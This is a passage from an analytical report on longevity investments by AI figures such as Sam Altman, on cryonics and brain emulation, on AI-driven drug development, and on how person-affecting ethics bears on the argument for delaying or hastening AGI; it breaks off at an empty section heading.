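Altos Labs announced $3 billion in funding in early 2022, which made it the best-funded startup in the field. Ye reports that longevity biotech companies raised $4.8 billion between 2021 and April 2025, so Altos accounted for well over half. Its backers include the technology investor Yuri Milner and, reportedly, Jeff Bezos. The money came from several investors, so headlines that call Altos Bezos's company are misleading about his stake. Even the whole $3 billion would be at most about 3% of his fortune, which has exceeded $100 billion for years. Altos Labs' *About*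 gives the company's mission as reversing "disease, injury and the disabilities that occur throughout life" and does not promise a longer maximum lifespan.

Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, co-founded NewLimit. The company wants to reset which genes are active in liver cells by delivering genetic instructions to them. It relies on AI to narrow down the about 10 million billion possible combinations of proteins it might use. *返老还童不是梦* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade site RFID世界网, reports that NewLimit's leading candidate improved alcohol tolerance in old mice. The company plans to start human trials in 2027, first in people with fatty liver disease.

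Bezos and Thiel also backed Unity Biotechnology, which tried to kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but linger and cause inflammation. In 2020 its drug for knee arthritis did no better than a placebo. A second drug, for an eye disease caused by diabetes, missed its main goal in a 2025 trial. Unity then laid off its staff and began to shut down.

| Backer | Role in AI | Company and sum | Date | Approach | Clinical result |
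|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Develops it, as head of OpenAI | Retro: $180 million of his own | 2021 | Cell recycling, cell replacement, reprogramming | First trial under way; no results public |
| Alphabet | Develops it, through Google | Calico: much of $3.5 billion or more, corporate money | From 2013 | Biology of aging; drugs for particular diseases | ALS drug failed; kidney drug in development |
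| Yuri Milner | Invests | Altos: part of $3 billion | 2022 | Cell rejuvenation | None known |
| Jeff Bezos | Founded Amazon, which develops AI | Altos: reportedly part of the same $3 billion | 2022 | Cell rejuvenation | None known |
| Brian Armstrong | Runs Coinbase, not an AI lab | NewLimit: part of more than $750 million | From 2021 | Reprogramming liver cells | First trial planned for 2027 |
| Peter Thiel | Invests; early backer of DeepMind | NewLimit: his firm led a $435 million round | 2026 | Reprogramming liver cells | First trial planned for 2027 |
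| Peter Thiel and Jeff Bezos | As above | Unity: parts of its early funding | 2010s | Killing senescent cells | Both main drugs failed; company wound up |

Altman is the only head of a leading AI lab known to have put a large part of his own money into a longevity company. Thiel, Milner and Armstrong may want very much to live longer, but none of them decides when an AI lab releases its next model.

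### A wish to live longer or an ordinary bet

Altman's investment in Retro could show that he wants to live longer, or it could be an ordinary financial bet. His investment in Helion, an energy company, supports the second reading because it was about twice as large, which suggests that he can invest heavily in a company without a personal motive. He said he looked for technologies that seem impossible today but that underlying trends might soon make workable. Retro also has outside investors who expect a return, and his shares in it are worth more than the $180 million he started with.

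Altman has said that he hopes to use Retro's treatments himself and that he was taking a diabetes drug for his own longevity, which a purely financial motive would not explain. We would know this even if he had never invested, and the size of his investment adds little evidence of how much he values a longer life. If he had spent $180 million on a private treatment, the money would be gone, and we could infer that he valued the treatment at least that much. Instead he exchanged the money for shares. For the chance of a longer life, he gave up only whatever he expected to lose by choosing Retro over a more profitable investment, and he may have expected to lose nothing.

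Altman can also easily afford to act on a wish to live longer. For someone with $4 billion, losing all $180 million would make little difference to daily life, while a small chance of ten more healthy years might be worth a great deal. So even a mild wish would be enough to explain the investment. Most plausibly, he both expected to make money and liked the idea of being a customer.

The investment is also a little puzzling for someone who expects AGI soon. OpenAI estimates, according to Axios, that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to US approval, and that only one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds. A project that began in 2026 would probably reach patients between 2036 and 2041. If AGI arrived in 2028 and did a century's work in biology within the following decade, as Dario Amodei thinks powerful AI might, much better treatments could be available before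 the drug reached the market. Someone sure of this would have little reason to fund a slow biotech company in order to live longer.

Longevity companies are a hedge against AGI coming late, which explains Altman's investments better than their timing does. He made his first in 2021, before ChatGPT, when AGI seemed further away to most people, but Greenfield reports that he planned to put in more in 2025. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will bring powerful treatments in time for them, and that in the other 20% of cases a longevity company has a one-in-ten chance of adding ten years to their life. On average the company adds only about ten weeks, but a billionaire might consider that worth the money.

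A company like Retro might also become more useful if AGI came early. GPT-4b micro proposed proteins, but people still had to make them and test them in cells. Better treatments designed by AI would also need factories and trials to reach patients, and Retro has built its own cell-therapy factory. Faster AI progress could therefore make Altman's shares more valuable, which gives him a small financial reason to want it.

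Altman's hope of using the treatments could instead make him less eager to accelerate AGI. Someone who expects an ordinary biotech company to give them another ten healthy years loses less by waiting for a safer AGI, as Bostrom's analysis also implies. The effect depends on how much faith the investor has in the company. Retro has only one drug in a first trial, so Altman does not yet have much reason to wait.

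## Cryonics, brain preservation and uploading

People who die before AGI arrives miss whatever medicine it brings, unless enough of their body or brain is preserved until then. Cryonics is the practice of preserving a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of revival. If it works, a person loses less by waiting for a safer AGI, which weakens the argument for haste.

### From deathbed to revival

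Cryonics begins when a doctor or nurse pronounces the patient dead. A team cools the body and pumps a cryoprotectant, a medical antifreeze, through the blood vessels to replace much of the water in the tissue. This keeps ice crystals from tearing the cells apart. If there is enough cryoprotectant, the tissue becomes a glass-like solid as it cools, a process called vitrification. The team then stores the whole body, or only the head, in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, where decay practically stops.

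Timing is the main difficulty. Within minutes after blood stops flowing, the walls of the brain's smallest vessels swell and clots form, so the cryoprotectant cannot get through. Harms (2026), in *Nectome*, puts the limit at about 15 minutes at normal temperatures, after which most of the brain is more or less permanently cut off. Max Harms is an AI safety researcher and a lifelong cryonics enthusiast, but he thinks most clients wait more than a day, and he gives only a 15% chance that the typical client's brain gets enough cryoprotectant in the regions that matter most.

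Nectome, the startup whose waiting list Sam Altman joined in 2018, uses chemical fixation. It first pumps in glutaraldehyde, a relative of formaldehyde that locks proteins in place, and then a cryoprotectant. The body can then stay in an industrial freezer at −32°C. In *Less Dead*, Nectome's founder, Song (2026), writes that the procedure must start within 12 minutes of death, so clients have to plan their deaths. In Oregon, where Nectome works, patients can get lethal drugs only if two doctors agree that they have less than six months to live. The patient would drink the drugs in a house with an operating room next door. A nurse would pronounce death perhaps 50 minutes later, and the team would start surgery at once.

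Nobody can yet revive a preserved person. One route would be to repair the original body. Doctors would have to reverse the damage from preservation and cure the disease and old age that killed the patient. If the patient was preserved by chemical fixation, they would also have to undo the bonds that the fixative formed. The other route is whole brain emulation, or uploading. Researchers would slice and scan the brain, map its neurons and connections, and run a working model of it on a computer. Emulation needs only the information in the brain, so the cells can be dead, but the map must include whatever stores memory and character.

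### Whether memories survive

Long-term memories do not depend on continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) cites operations in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops. The patients wake with their memories and personalities largely intact. Their memories must therefore be stored in something more durable than electrical activity, which most neuroscientists think is the pattern and strength of connections between neurons.

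Tiny worms are the only animals known to have kept a learned behavior through vitrification and revival. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) describes the experiment, which one of the paper's authors carried out and nobody has independently replicated. The result shows little about people, because the worm has about 300 neurons and a human has roughly 86 billion.

In larger brains, researchers have shown only that the structure survives. Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy preserved a rabbit's brain by fixation and cold in 2016 and won a prize of more than $26,000, Fortune reported. They won a second prize in 2018 for a pig's brain. The judges checked whether they could trace connections from neuron to neuron. Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who co-founded the organization behind the prizes, complained in 2015 that ordinary cryonics failed this test even in ideal laboratory conditions.

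In March 2026 Nectome reported equally good results in pigs under conditions closer to a real death. But Harms points out that the pigs were young and healthy and, as far as he knows, had not swallowed the lethal drugs. Nectome has practiced on donated human bodies, but as of April 2026 it had not preserved any clients. Harms thinks there is a 75% chance that it will lose significant parts of many of its early clients while it gains experience.

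Even a perfectly preserved brain might not hold recoverable memories. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists and asked them to assume that someone had successfully preserved an animal's brain by fixation and cold. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that the brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents were near the median. The median estimate of the chance that someone could build an emulation with the animal's long-term memories was 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of its brain cells while it was alive.

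The first two medians are almost the same, which is odd because a full emulation needs far more information than a few memories do. Respondents may think that a preserved brain holds either nearly everything or nearly nothing, or they may have been guessing. The response rate was only 7% among general neuroscientists and 12% among memory specialists, and one of the authors works for a foundation devoted to preservation. The 33 specialists were less optimistic, with a median of 30% on the first question against 50% for the others, but that gap could be due to chance.

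Emulation research has reached the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. In early 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain, built from a map of its wiring, to a simulated body. Song, who advises Eon, calls this a "partial upload". The model neurons are very simple, and the brain model does not control the body in detail. Software reads a rough direction of movement from its activity and then generates the body's movements. Some of the behavior is lifelike, but it is instinctive, so the model does not show that a scan can recover what a particular fly had learned. Hayworth criticized Eon's announcement as misleading.

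The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Superintelligence could make these dates much earlier. A long wait also matters less to preserved people than to anyone else, provided their storage lasts.

### Who has signed up

Altman paid Nectome a $10,000 deposit, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*. He was running Y Combinator, which was backing Nectome at the time, so he may have made the deposit partly to show support. Korosec (2018) reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* that the company had raised more than $200,000 in such deposits when the MIT Media Lab cut ties with it.

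Other people in this report have made firmer arrangements. Peter Thiel said in 2023 that he had signed up for cryonics, though more as an ideological statement, and that he did not necessarily expect it to work. Ray Kurzweil has described freezing as his fallback in case he does not live long enough. British newspapers reported in 2013 that Nick Bostrom had arranged for Alcor, a cryonics organization in Arizona, to preserve his head. Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote a book about a future economy of emulated brains, is also an Alcor customer. Eliezer Yudkowsky signed up with the Cryonics Institute in Michigan and pays for it through life insurance. Yudkowsky and Harms, who bought two preservations from Nectome, are among the people most opposed to building superintelligence soon.

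Very few others have joined them. Harms estimates that Alcor and the Cryonics Institute have each preserved about 250 people in roughly 50 years, and that fewer than 50 people a year are preserved worldwide. Even on LessWrong, where cryonics is a familiar topic, only a few percent of survey respondents in the early 2010s had signed up.

Price is one obstacle. Nectome charges $250,000, though early buyers could pay as little as $20,000. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists chemical fixation at $45,000 for the brain and $100,000 for the whole body. Song expects Nectome to preserve thousands of people a year within a few years, but Harms considers that forecast wildly optimistic.

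### Whether a copy is the same person

Repair would revive the original brain, but uploading destroys it during scanning and runs a copy. *Biostasis* (2024), a research roadmap, distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the brain's inner workings, from a simulation, which reproduces only its outward behavior. A simulation might talk exactly like the dead person but have no experiences. Some researchers think the right computation would be enough to produce experience. Others think the hardware would need the same kind of physical interactions as a brain, which might require a special type of chip.

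Suppose the emulation is conscious and remembers the dead person's life. The argument that it is the same person is that people persist as a pattern of memories and character, and the emulation has that pattern. Patients whose brains show no electrical activity during surgery still wake up as themselves, and people remain the same person even though the body replaces much of its material over a lifetime.

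The usual objection is that a computer could run two emulations from one scan. Their experiences would immediately diverge, so they would be two people, and they could not both be the one who died. It would be strange if a single emulation were the original person only because nobody had started a second. The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that identity is not preserved in such cases but argued that this does not matter as long as someone in the future has the right psychological connections to you. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 54% thought that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, while 27% thought the person would survive.

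Whether an emulation would be the same person affects how much preservation is worth on a person-affecting view. If the emulation is someone new, it does nothing for the person who died, so the value of preservation to them depends only on the chance of repair. Nectome lets clients refuse uploading, or put it off until 1,000 others have done it and liked it. But the experience of those 1,000 could not show whether people survive uploading, because an emulation with all of someone's memories would feel that it was that person whether or not it was.

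### Preservation instead of haste

On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year before AGI, and a successful launch gives survivors 1,400 years. If P(doom) is 20%, a launch gives survivors an average of 1,120 years. A one-year delay adds a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, an average loss of 28 years. Preservation reduces that loss to 28 × (1 − s) years, where s is the chance that someone who dies before AGI will later come back to life as the same person, given that AGI goes well. The loss is about 25 years if s is 10% and 17 years if s is 40%.

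The benefit of waiting is greater safety. If a year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, P(doom) falls from 20% to 18%, and those two percentage points are worth 28 years (2% of 1,400). Without preservation, the cost and benefit of the first year almost cancel out, and Bostrom's model recommends waiting only about eight months. Adding s to that model produces much longer delays:

| Chance of revival (s) | Best delay | P(doom) at launch |
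|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 19% |
| 10% | 1.6 years | 17% |
| 40% | 5.4 years | 11% |
| 80% | 19 years | 3% |

The table assumes that revived people also get 1,400 years and that an AI that kills the living destroys the preserved too. A realistic s is probably well below 40%, because the neuroscientists' median was for ideal preservation and left out whether the storage will last and whether anyone will revive the dead. If the chances of a good procedure, lasting storage and someone willing to revive the dead were each 70%, the 40% would fall to about 14%. Storage failed in the 1970s, when several bodies thawed in a cemetery vault in Chatsworth, California, after the money for their upkeep ran out.

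Even a small chance of success, s, can make cryonics worthwhile. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years, for example, is worth 42 years on average. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant observed that replacing P(doom) with the chance that cryonics fails turns the paper into a good argument for cryonics. The argument is stronger for cryonics than for launching AGI, because a launch risks the 40 years that the average person has left, along with everyone else's lives, whereas ordinary cryonics takes place after death and costs only money.

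Harms goes further in *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay that Nectome paid for. He argues that if preservation were normal, especially among people who work in technology, there would be less need to build AI as fast as possible. He concedes that preserved people would die with everyone else if AI destroyed humanity. Preservation also would not prevent the illness and decline that people would suffer before death if AI were delayed.

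Several participants asked why Bostrom's paper ignores preservation. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics would make a later launch better for existing people. He sees "at least a somewhat decent chance" that current methods already work and have for decades. But he called uptake negligible and the social obstacles formidable. He also said that leaving one's social world for an unknown time makes preservation less attractive. He thinks people would accept longevity medicine more readily.

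Fewer than one in a million of the roughly 63 million people who die each year are preserved, which supports his point about uptake. A planner who cares about everyone must multiply s by the share of people who sign up. If 1% did so and s were 40%, the average person would still lose 27.9 years from a year's delay, instead of 28. At Sparks's price per brain, preserving everyone who dies in a year would cost about $2.8 trillion. Harms expects costs to fall with scale, but Nectome's method would still be unavailable to people who die suddenly or live where assisted dying is illegal.

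Low uptake of cryonics also raises a doubt about Bostrom's model, in which people would accept a high P(doom) for a chance at a very long life. If current methods have a decent chance of working, people who could afford cryonics are turning down such a chance. They may want 1,400 years of life less than Bostrom assumes. But most have probably never looked into cryonics, and many who have think it will fail, so their refusal is only weak evidence of how much they would risk for a treatment they believed in.

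## How much life AGI could add, and how soon

The argument for accepting risk depends on how many more years the average living person could expect if AGI went well. Bostrom's lowest figure is 60 years instead of 40, and his main figure is 1,400. Amodei's doubled lifespan of about 150 would leave someone in their early thirties, roughly the average age, with about 115 more years.

### What each figure requires

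In rich countries, an adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years from around age 30. If medicine halved the risk at every age, a 70-year-old would have the risk a 62-year-old has now, and people would live about eight years longer. By the same rule, curing all cancers, which cause 18% of deaths, would add a little over two years, close to the three that Larry Page mentioned.

Adding 20 years in this way would mean cutting the risk of death by more than 80% at every age. Bostrom calls the 20-year case very modest and suggests it might apply if aging remained untreated. It is modest compared with 1,400 years, but would still be an extraordinary achievement. Poor countries could get part of the gain from existing medicine, since life expectancy in Japan is already more than ten years above the world average of 73.

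Bostrom derives the 1,400-year figure from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, which he puts at 0.05% to 0.08% a year. He uses 0.07%, which gives 1/0.0007, or about 1,430 years. The ends of the range would give 2,000 and 1,250 years. He considers the figure conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides, and because he ignores the possibility of backup copies of minds.

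The calculation works only if the risk never rises with age. If medicine only slows aging, the risk still rises but takes longer to double. The table shows what happens in that case to people who start at age 30 with a 0.07% risk.

| Speed of aging | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|
| As now | 82 |
| One half | 117 |
| One third | 147 |
| One tenth | 291 |
| One hundredth | 745 |
| Zero | 1,020 |

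Doubling lifespan would require medicine to slow aging to about a third of its present speed, and reaching Bostrom's figure would require it to stop aging almost completely. Even stopping aging would not be enough for people who are already old. An 80-year-old has about a 5% chance of dying each year, and would live about 19 more years on average if aging stopped then. To live much longer, they would need rejuvenation, which Bostrom assumes.

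The world would also have to stay safe for a very long time. A 0.1% yearly chance of a war or other disaster that killed everyone would, by itself, cut the 1,400 years to fewer than 600.

Nobody knows how likely each outcome is, but the average number of years people would have left depends mostly on the chance of stopping aging. Suppose that, if AGI goes well, there is a 10% chance that aging is stopped and people have 1,400 years left, a 30% chance that they have 115 and a 60% chance that they have 60. The average is about 210 years, and 140 of those come from the 10% chance of stopping aging.

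### Escape velocity

People who expect such long lives usually expect them to come from a series of treatments, each of which only has to keep a person alive until the next. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who popularized this idea as "longevity escape velocity", used to say that the first person to live to 1,000 "is probably already alive today", according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026).

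Suppose each person has a predicted date of death, and medicine pushes it back by 0.2 years per calendar year until 2036, which is close to the historical pace in the longest-lived countries, and by 1.2 years per year after that. A 60-year-old with 25 years left in 2026 has 17 left in 2036 (25 − 10 + 2). After that, medicine adds more time than passes, so in 2046, at age 80, the same person has 19 years left. Someone who is 80 in 2026, with nine years left, has only one left in 2036. Most people in that position would die just before treatments that could have saved them became available.

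Reaching escape velocity requires much less medical progress than reaching a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If medicine added exactly one year of life expectancy per year from the age of 60, people would keep a 60-year-old's risk of death, about 0.9% a year, and live for about another century on average. To reach 1,400 years, later treatments would have to lower the risk to that of someone in their early twenties.

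Past trends give little reason to expect escape velocity from ordinary progress. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed, and estimated that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

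Critics usually reply that forecasters have announced such limits before and been wrong. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about two and a half years per decade since 1840, passing one supposed ceiling after another. But much of that rise came from preventing deaths among children and younger adults, and those gains can't be repeated. The biologist Steven Austad instead bases his reply on drugs he expects to act on aging itself, and he has bet Olshansky that someone born by 2000 will live to 150.

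Olshansky and his colleagues allow for that possibility, since they call radical life extension implausible unless medicine can markedly slow aging. Their findings therefore weaken Amodei's argument from the 20th-century trend more than they weaken the hope itself. His evidence from animals is stronger. He writes that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and that some turtles live for 200 years, so long lives are biologically possible. It is unknown whether a drug that works in rats would do as much in people, who already live much longer for their size.

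### From an idea to longer lives

A treatment has to pass through several steps before it lengthens anyone's life, and AI can speed up some of them much more than others.

| Step | Where AI can save time | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Finding a gene or protein to act on | Experiments to confirm that it matters |
| Molecule | Designing and ranking candidates | Making and testing them |
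| Animal work | Predicting which candidates are poisonous | Waiting for animals to age |
| Human trials | Choosing doses, finding patients | Waiting to see who stays healthy |
| Approval | Preparing and checking documents | Regulators' review |
| Manufacture | Designing the process | Building factories |
| Access | Planning supply | Paying for treatment, training staff |

Human trials are usually the slowest step. OpenAI puts the median time in clinical development at 8.3 years for innovative drugs, out of 12 to 15 years from research to approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now takes about ten months to review an application, so even an instant decision would save less than a year.

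Amodei has in mind an AI that does everything a biologist does, including planning experiments and directing people or robots to carry them out. He argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He believes AI can shorten clinical trials too. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Covid vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

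In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), the genomics researcher Ruxandra Teslo replies that a better drug makes a trial more likely to succeed but doesn't necessarily make it faster. Her example is osteoporosis, in which bones become fragile. Rat studies predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that 83.7% of the final-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58% for drugs in general. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage development. Fractures are rare, so companies must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Teslo argues that aging is the extreme case because researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades to show an effect on mortality or lasting health.

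Whether Amodei or Teslo is right depends on how well the treatment works. About 22 in 1,000 people die in the year after they turn 70. If a treatment lowered their risk of death to that of 30-year-olds, about one would die, and a one-year trial with 1,000 people in each group would clearly show that it worked. A drug that cut deaths by a tenth would lower the 22 deaths to 20, and researchers would need about 130,000 volunteers to have a good chance of detecting the difference in a year. Amodei's argument holds for true rejuvenation, and Teslo's for the drugs that are likely to come first, which might slow aging only slightly. Even for rejuvenation, a one-year trial could not show whether the effect lasts or whether tumors appear ten years later.

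A faster approach is to use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that reliably predicts a benefit long before patients feel it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asks regulators to prepare for AI that helps develop surrogates, especially for aging, and that simulates comparison groups in trials. He warns that without reform, the volume of new drugs will overwhelm the system. Teslo agrees that surrogates matter but points out that researchers needed 12 years to get bone density qualified as one for osteoporosis trials, mainly because of scattered data, weak funding and an opaque process.

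Teslo also argues that AI cannot learn to predict what happens in people without much more human data, and that only trials provide that data. A reader on Asimov Press replied that AGI would need no more data than human researchers do, and might find much faster ways to get it, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. That is possible, but it assumes that scientists could tell whether a simulation had correctly predicted 30 years of human aging. They would have to check it against people who had lived through those years, and existing medical records include no one who took the new treatment.

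In his June essay, Amodei expects powerful AI within a year or two if current trends continue. Adding the five to ten years he allows for a century of progress gives a date between 2032 and 2038. If trials instead kept their usual pace, a drug that entered them in 2028 would reach patients around 2037. That falls within the same range, but Amodei expects many rounds of discovery by then, while the slower schedule allows only one.

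Treatments then have to reach people. Amodei thinks medicine has a good record here, but many patients in Africa waited more than a decade for the effective HIV drugs that arrived in 1996. Long lags also reduce the average gain in life, because people die while waiting. With Bostrom's constant 2.5% annual risk of death, 22% of people would die during a ten-year lag, and the average would fall from 1,400 years to about 1,100. That overstates the loss, since at present death rates fewer than a tenth of those now alive would die within ten years.

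### An AI-designed drug and six aging clocks

Rentosertib, a drug for the fatal lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is among the best evidence of what AI has achieved so far. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this took about 18 months. The usual time is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

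In a 12-week trial in China, researchers gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo. Patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98 ml more air at the end than at the start, while the placebo group lost 20 ml. Seven patients stopped because of liver problems. The trial mainly tested safety, and a larger one began in July 2026.

Insilico then applied aging clocks to blood samples from the trial to look for an effect on aging. Aging clocks are statistical models that estimate a person's biological age, in this case from proteins in the blood. In *Proteomic aging clock predicts mortality and risk of common age-related diseases*, Argentieri, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that people whose estimated biological age was high for their actual age were more likely to fall ill and die.

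The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that 42 of the 71 patients agreed to take part in the analysis. Researchers measured 2,841 proteins and ran the results through six aging clocks from different groups. The treated patients scored as younger than the placebo group on all six. The largest effect came in week four among patients who took 30 mg twice a day, who scored 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected on the clocks trained on chronological age.

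The agreement is impressive because aging clocks often contradict each other, as *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) points out. A quirk of one clock is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But all six clocks used the same blood from the same few patients, about ten per group, and lung fibrosis itself changes proteins in the blood. A drug that healed the lungs could make the blood look younger without slowing aging anywhere else. The researchers say they cannot yet tell whether the drug slowed aging or only healed the lungs, but a trial in people with healthy lungs could distinguish the two.

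A younger reading on an aging clock would not prove that people live longer. Gray hair also predicts death, but dyeing it does not extend life. To validate a clock, researchers would have to show that drugs that lower its reading also prevent disease and death, which means waiting for those results at least once. No regulator currently approves drugs on the basis of a clock.

Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, rejects the idea that AI has brought doubled lifespans within reach. When the Wall Street Journal asked him about it in September 2026, he called it "absolute nonsense" (Negrin Ochoa, 2026, *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*). He said that in 150 years of drug discovery, no drug had been clinically proven to extend life, and that it would take a decade to prove that rentosertib acts on aging, if regulators approve it at all.

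His claim about drugs is literally false, since antibiotics and many heart drugs extend the lives of sick people, but he presumably meant that no drug is known to make healthy people live longer. His caution is more credible because he has a financial interest in sounding hopeful. Two days later he was more optimistic, in a remark quoted in the headline of Vincent (2026), *Insilico’s co-CEO hopes ‘we might have a chance to stop biological aging’*. Neither comment directly contradicts Amodei, whose forecast concerns AI much more capable than the system that designed rentosertib.

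### The first attempt to make cells younger inside a person

Rentosertib might slow aging, but extending the lives of people who are already old would require reversing it. The first human test of a treatment meant to do this began in April 2026, when a doctor in California injected Life Biosciences' ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, a disease that destroys the optic nerve.

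ER-100 uses a harmless virus to carry three of the four Yamanaka genes into cells of the eye. The company left out the fourth because it can cause cancer. Patients take the antibiotic doxycycline to switch the genes on, and the genes should switch off when patients stop taking it. *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the treatment doubled the number of surviving nerve cells and restored some vision in a 2020 mouse study.

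凤凰网's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the first results. The trial will include up to 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and six with another optic nerve disease. The first three received the lowest dose. On day 56, two of them showed signs of a wider field of vision, and none had reported serious side effects.

Three patients are too few to rule out chance, because people's scores on vision tests vary from day to day. The patients were also due to take doxycycline for eight weeks, or 56 days, so these results can't show whether any improvement lasts once the genes are off. The trial will follow patients for up to five years, mainly to check safety. Critics worry that the switch might leave the genes slightly active until cells lose their identity and form tumors.

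Life Biosciences chose the eye because it is enclosed and easy to monitor, but those same features make success there limited evidence for the rest of the body. To treat the whole body, doctors would have to deliver the genes safely to many organs, each with its own cell types and cancer risk. The company says it is treating one disease at a time and does not yet aim to rejuvenate the whole body.

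### Longer lives without AGI

Neither rentosertib nor ER-100 needed AGI. If narrower AI could deliver most of the extra years, people would have less reason to risk extinction to get them.

This seems possible for a modest gain. To give the average person 20 more years over the next 40, medicine would have to add half a year of life per calendar year, about two and a half times the pace in the example above. Narrower AI already speeds up the start of drug development, but the one and a half to three and a half years saved on rentosertib are a small part of the 12 to 15 that the whole process takes. It would help more if it raised the share of drugs that succeed. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) stresses that a model's prediction is still not evidence that a drug helps patients, so trials would still be needed.

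Governments could speed up those trials without any advance in AI. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified. Teslo's industry contacts estimate that sites there begin dosing patients about twice as fast as US sites. Better measures of aging would also help. Bozrova (2026), in *From snake oil to biohacking*, reports that the US research agency ARPA-H committed $144 million in March 2026 to developing such measures and testing drugs meant to slow aging.

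Narrower AI is much less likely to deliver 1,400 years of life soon. It works best where researchers already have plenty of data and a clear goal, such as finding a molecule that blocks a known protein. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes Martin Borch Jensen, the chief scientist of Gordian Biotechnology, as saying that AI will get stuck on questions that need data "we can't scale". Stopping aging throughout the body probably requires discoveries that nobody can yet state as a design problem. An AI that could do all of a biologist's work might make those discoveries sooner, but it would face some of the same data shortages. Human researchers with narrower tools might also make them eventually, though perhaps too late for most people alive today.

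## Whose interests count

If nobody builds AGI, human researchers may still learn to stop aging in a century or two. People born after that would have long lives anyway, so only those who died in the meantime would miss out. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on giving people alive now some priority over people who may live later. Philosophers have disagreed about that priority for more than fifty years.

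### Making people happy and making happy people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson put the person-affecting idea in a slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." He was objecting to a kind of utilitarianism that gives a couple a moral reason to have a happy child, just as it gives them a reason to help a neighbor. Narveson thought we owe duties to particular people. If the couple stay childless, there is no child who misses out on a happy life.

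Derek Parfit found a serious difficulty for this view, which he called the non-identity problem. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child and gives it a bad start in life. Had she waited several years, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and given that child a better start. Most people think she should have waited, but her decision was not worse for the child she had, whose life is worth living and who would otherwise never have existed.

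The problem is severe for a decision as large as launching superintelligence, which would change when people all over the world meet and have children. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, noted that any action with a significant effect on the future will probably change which sperm fertilize which eggs, so it typically makes no future person better or worse off. Suppose a hasty launch left humanity alive but permanently oppressed. The people born two centuries later would not be the same people who would have been born after a careful launch. As long as their lives were even barely worth living, the haste would not have harmed them.

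Defenders of the person-affecting view disagree about who counts. The strictest version counts only people alive at the time of the choice. A slightly broader version adds people who will exist whatever we choose, but there are few of them beyond babies already in the womb, because of the non-identity problem. Actualists count everyone who will in fact exist, which has the odd result that whether a choice is right can depend on whether one makes it. Parfit also considered a wide version, on which causing someone to exist can benefit that person. This version explains why the girl should have waited, but it often reaches conclusions close to those of the impersonal view. Bostrom's 2026 argument needs one of the narrower versions.

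Many defenders also accept the Asymmetry, the claim that a life's happiness gives us no reason to create it, though its misery would give us a reason not to. Critics ask why future happiness should count as a reason to extend a life but not to create one. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that many supporters of the Asymmetry see an important difference between a child who dies, whose interests and preferences are thwarted, and a child who was never conceived and so had none. This is a good reason to care more about saving lives than creating them, but it is weaker for very long lives, because few people today have wishes about what they will be doing in the year 3000.

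### The same choice on two views

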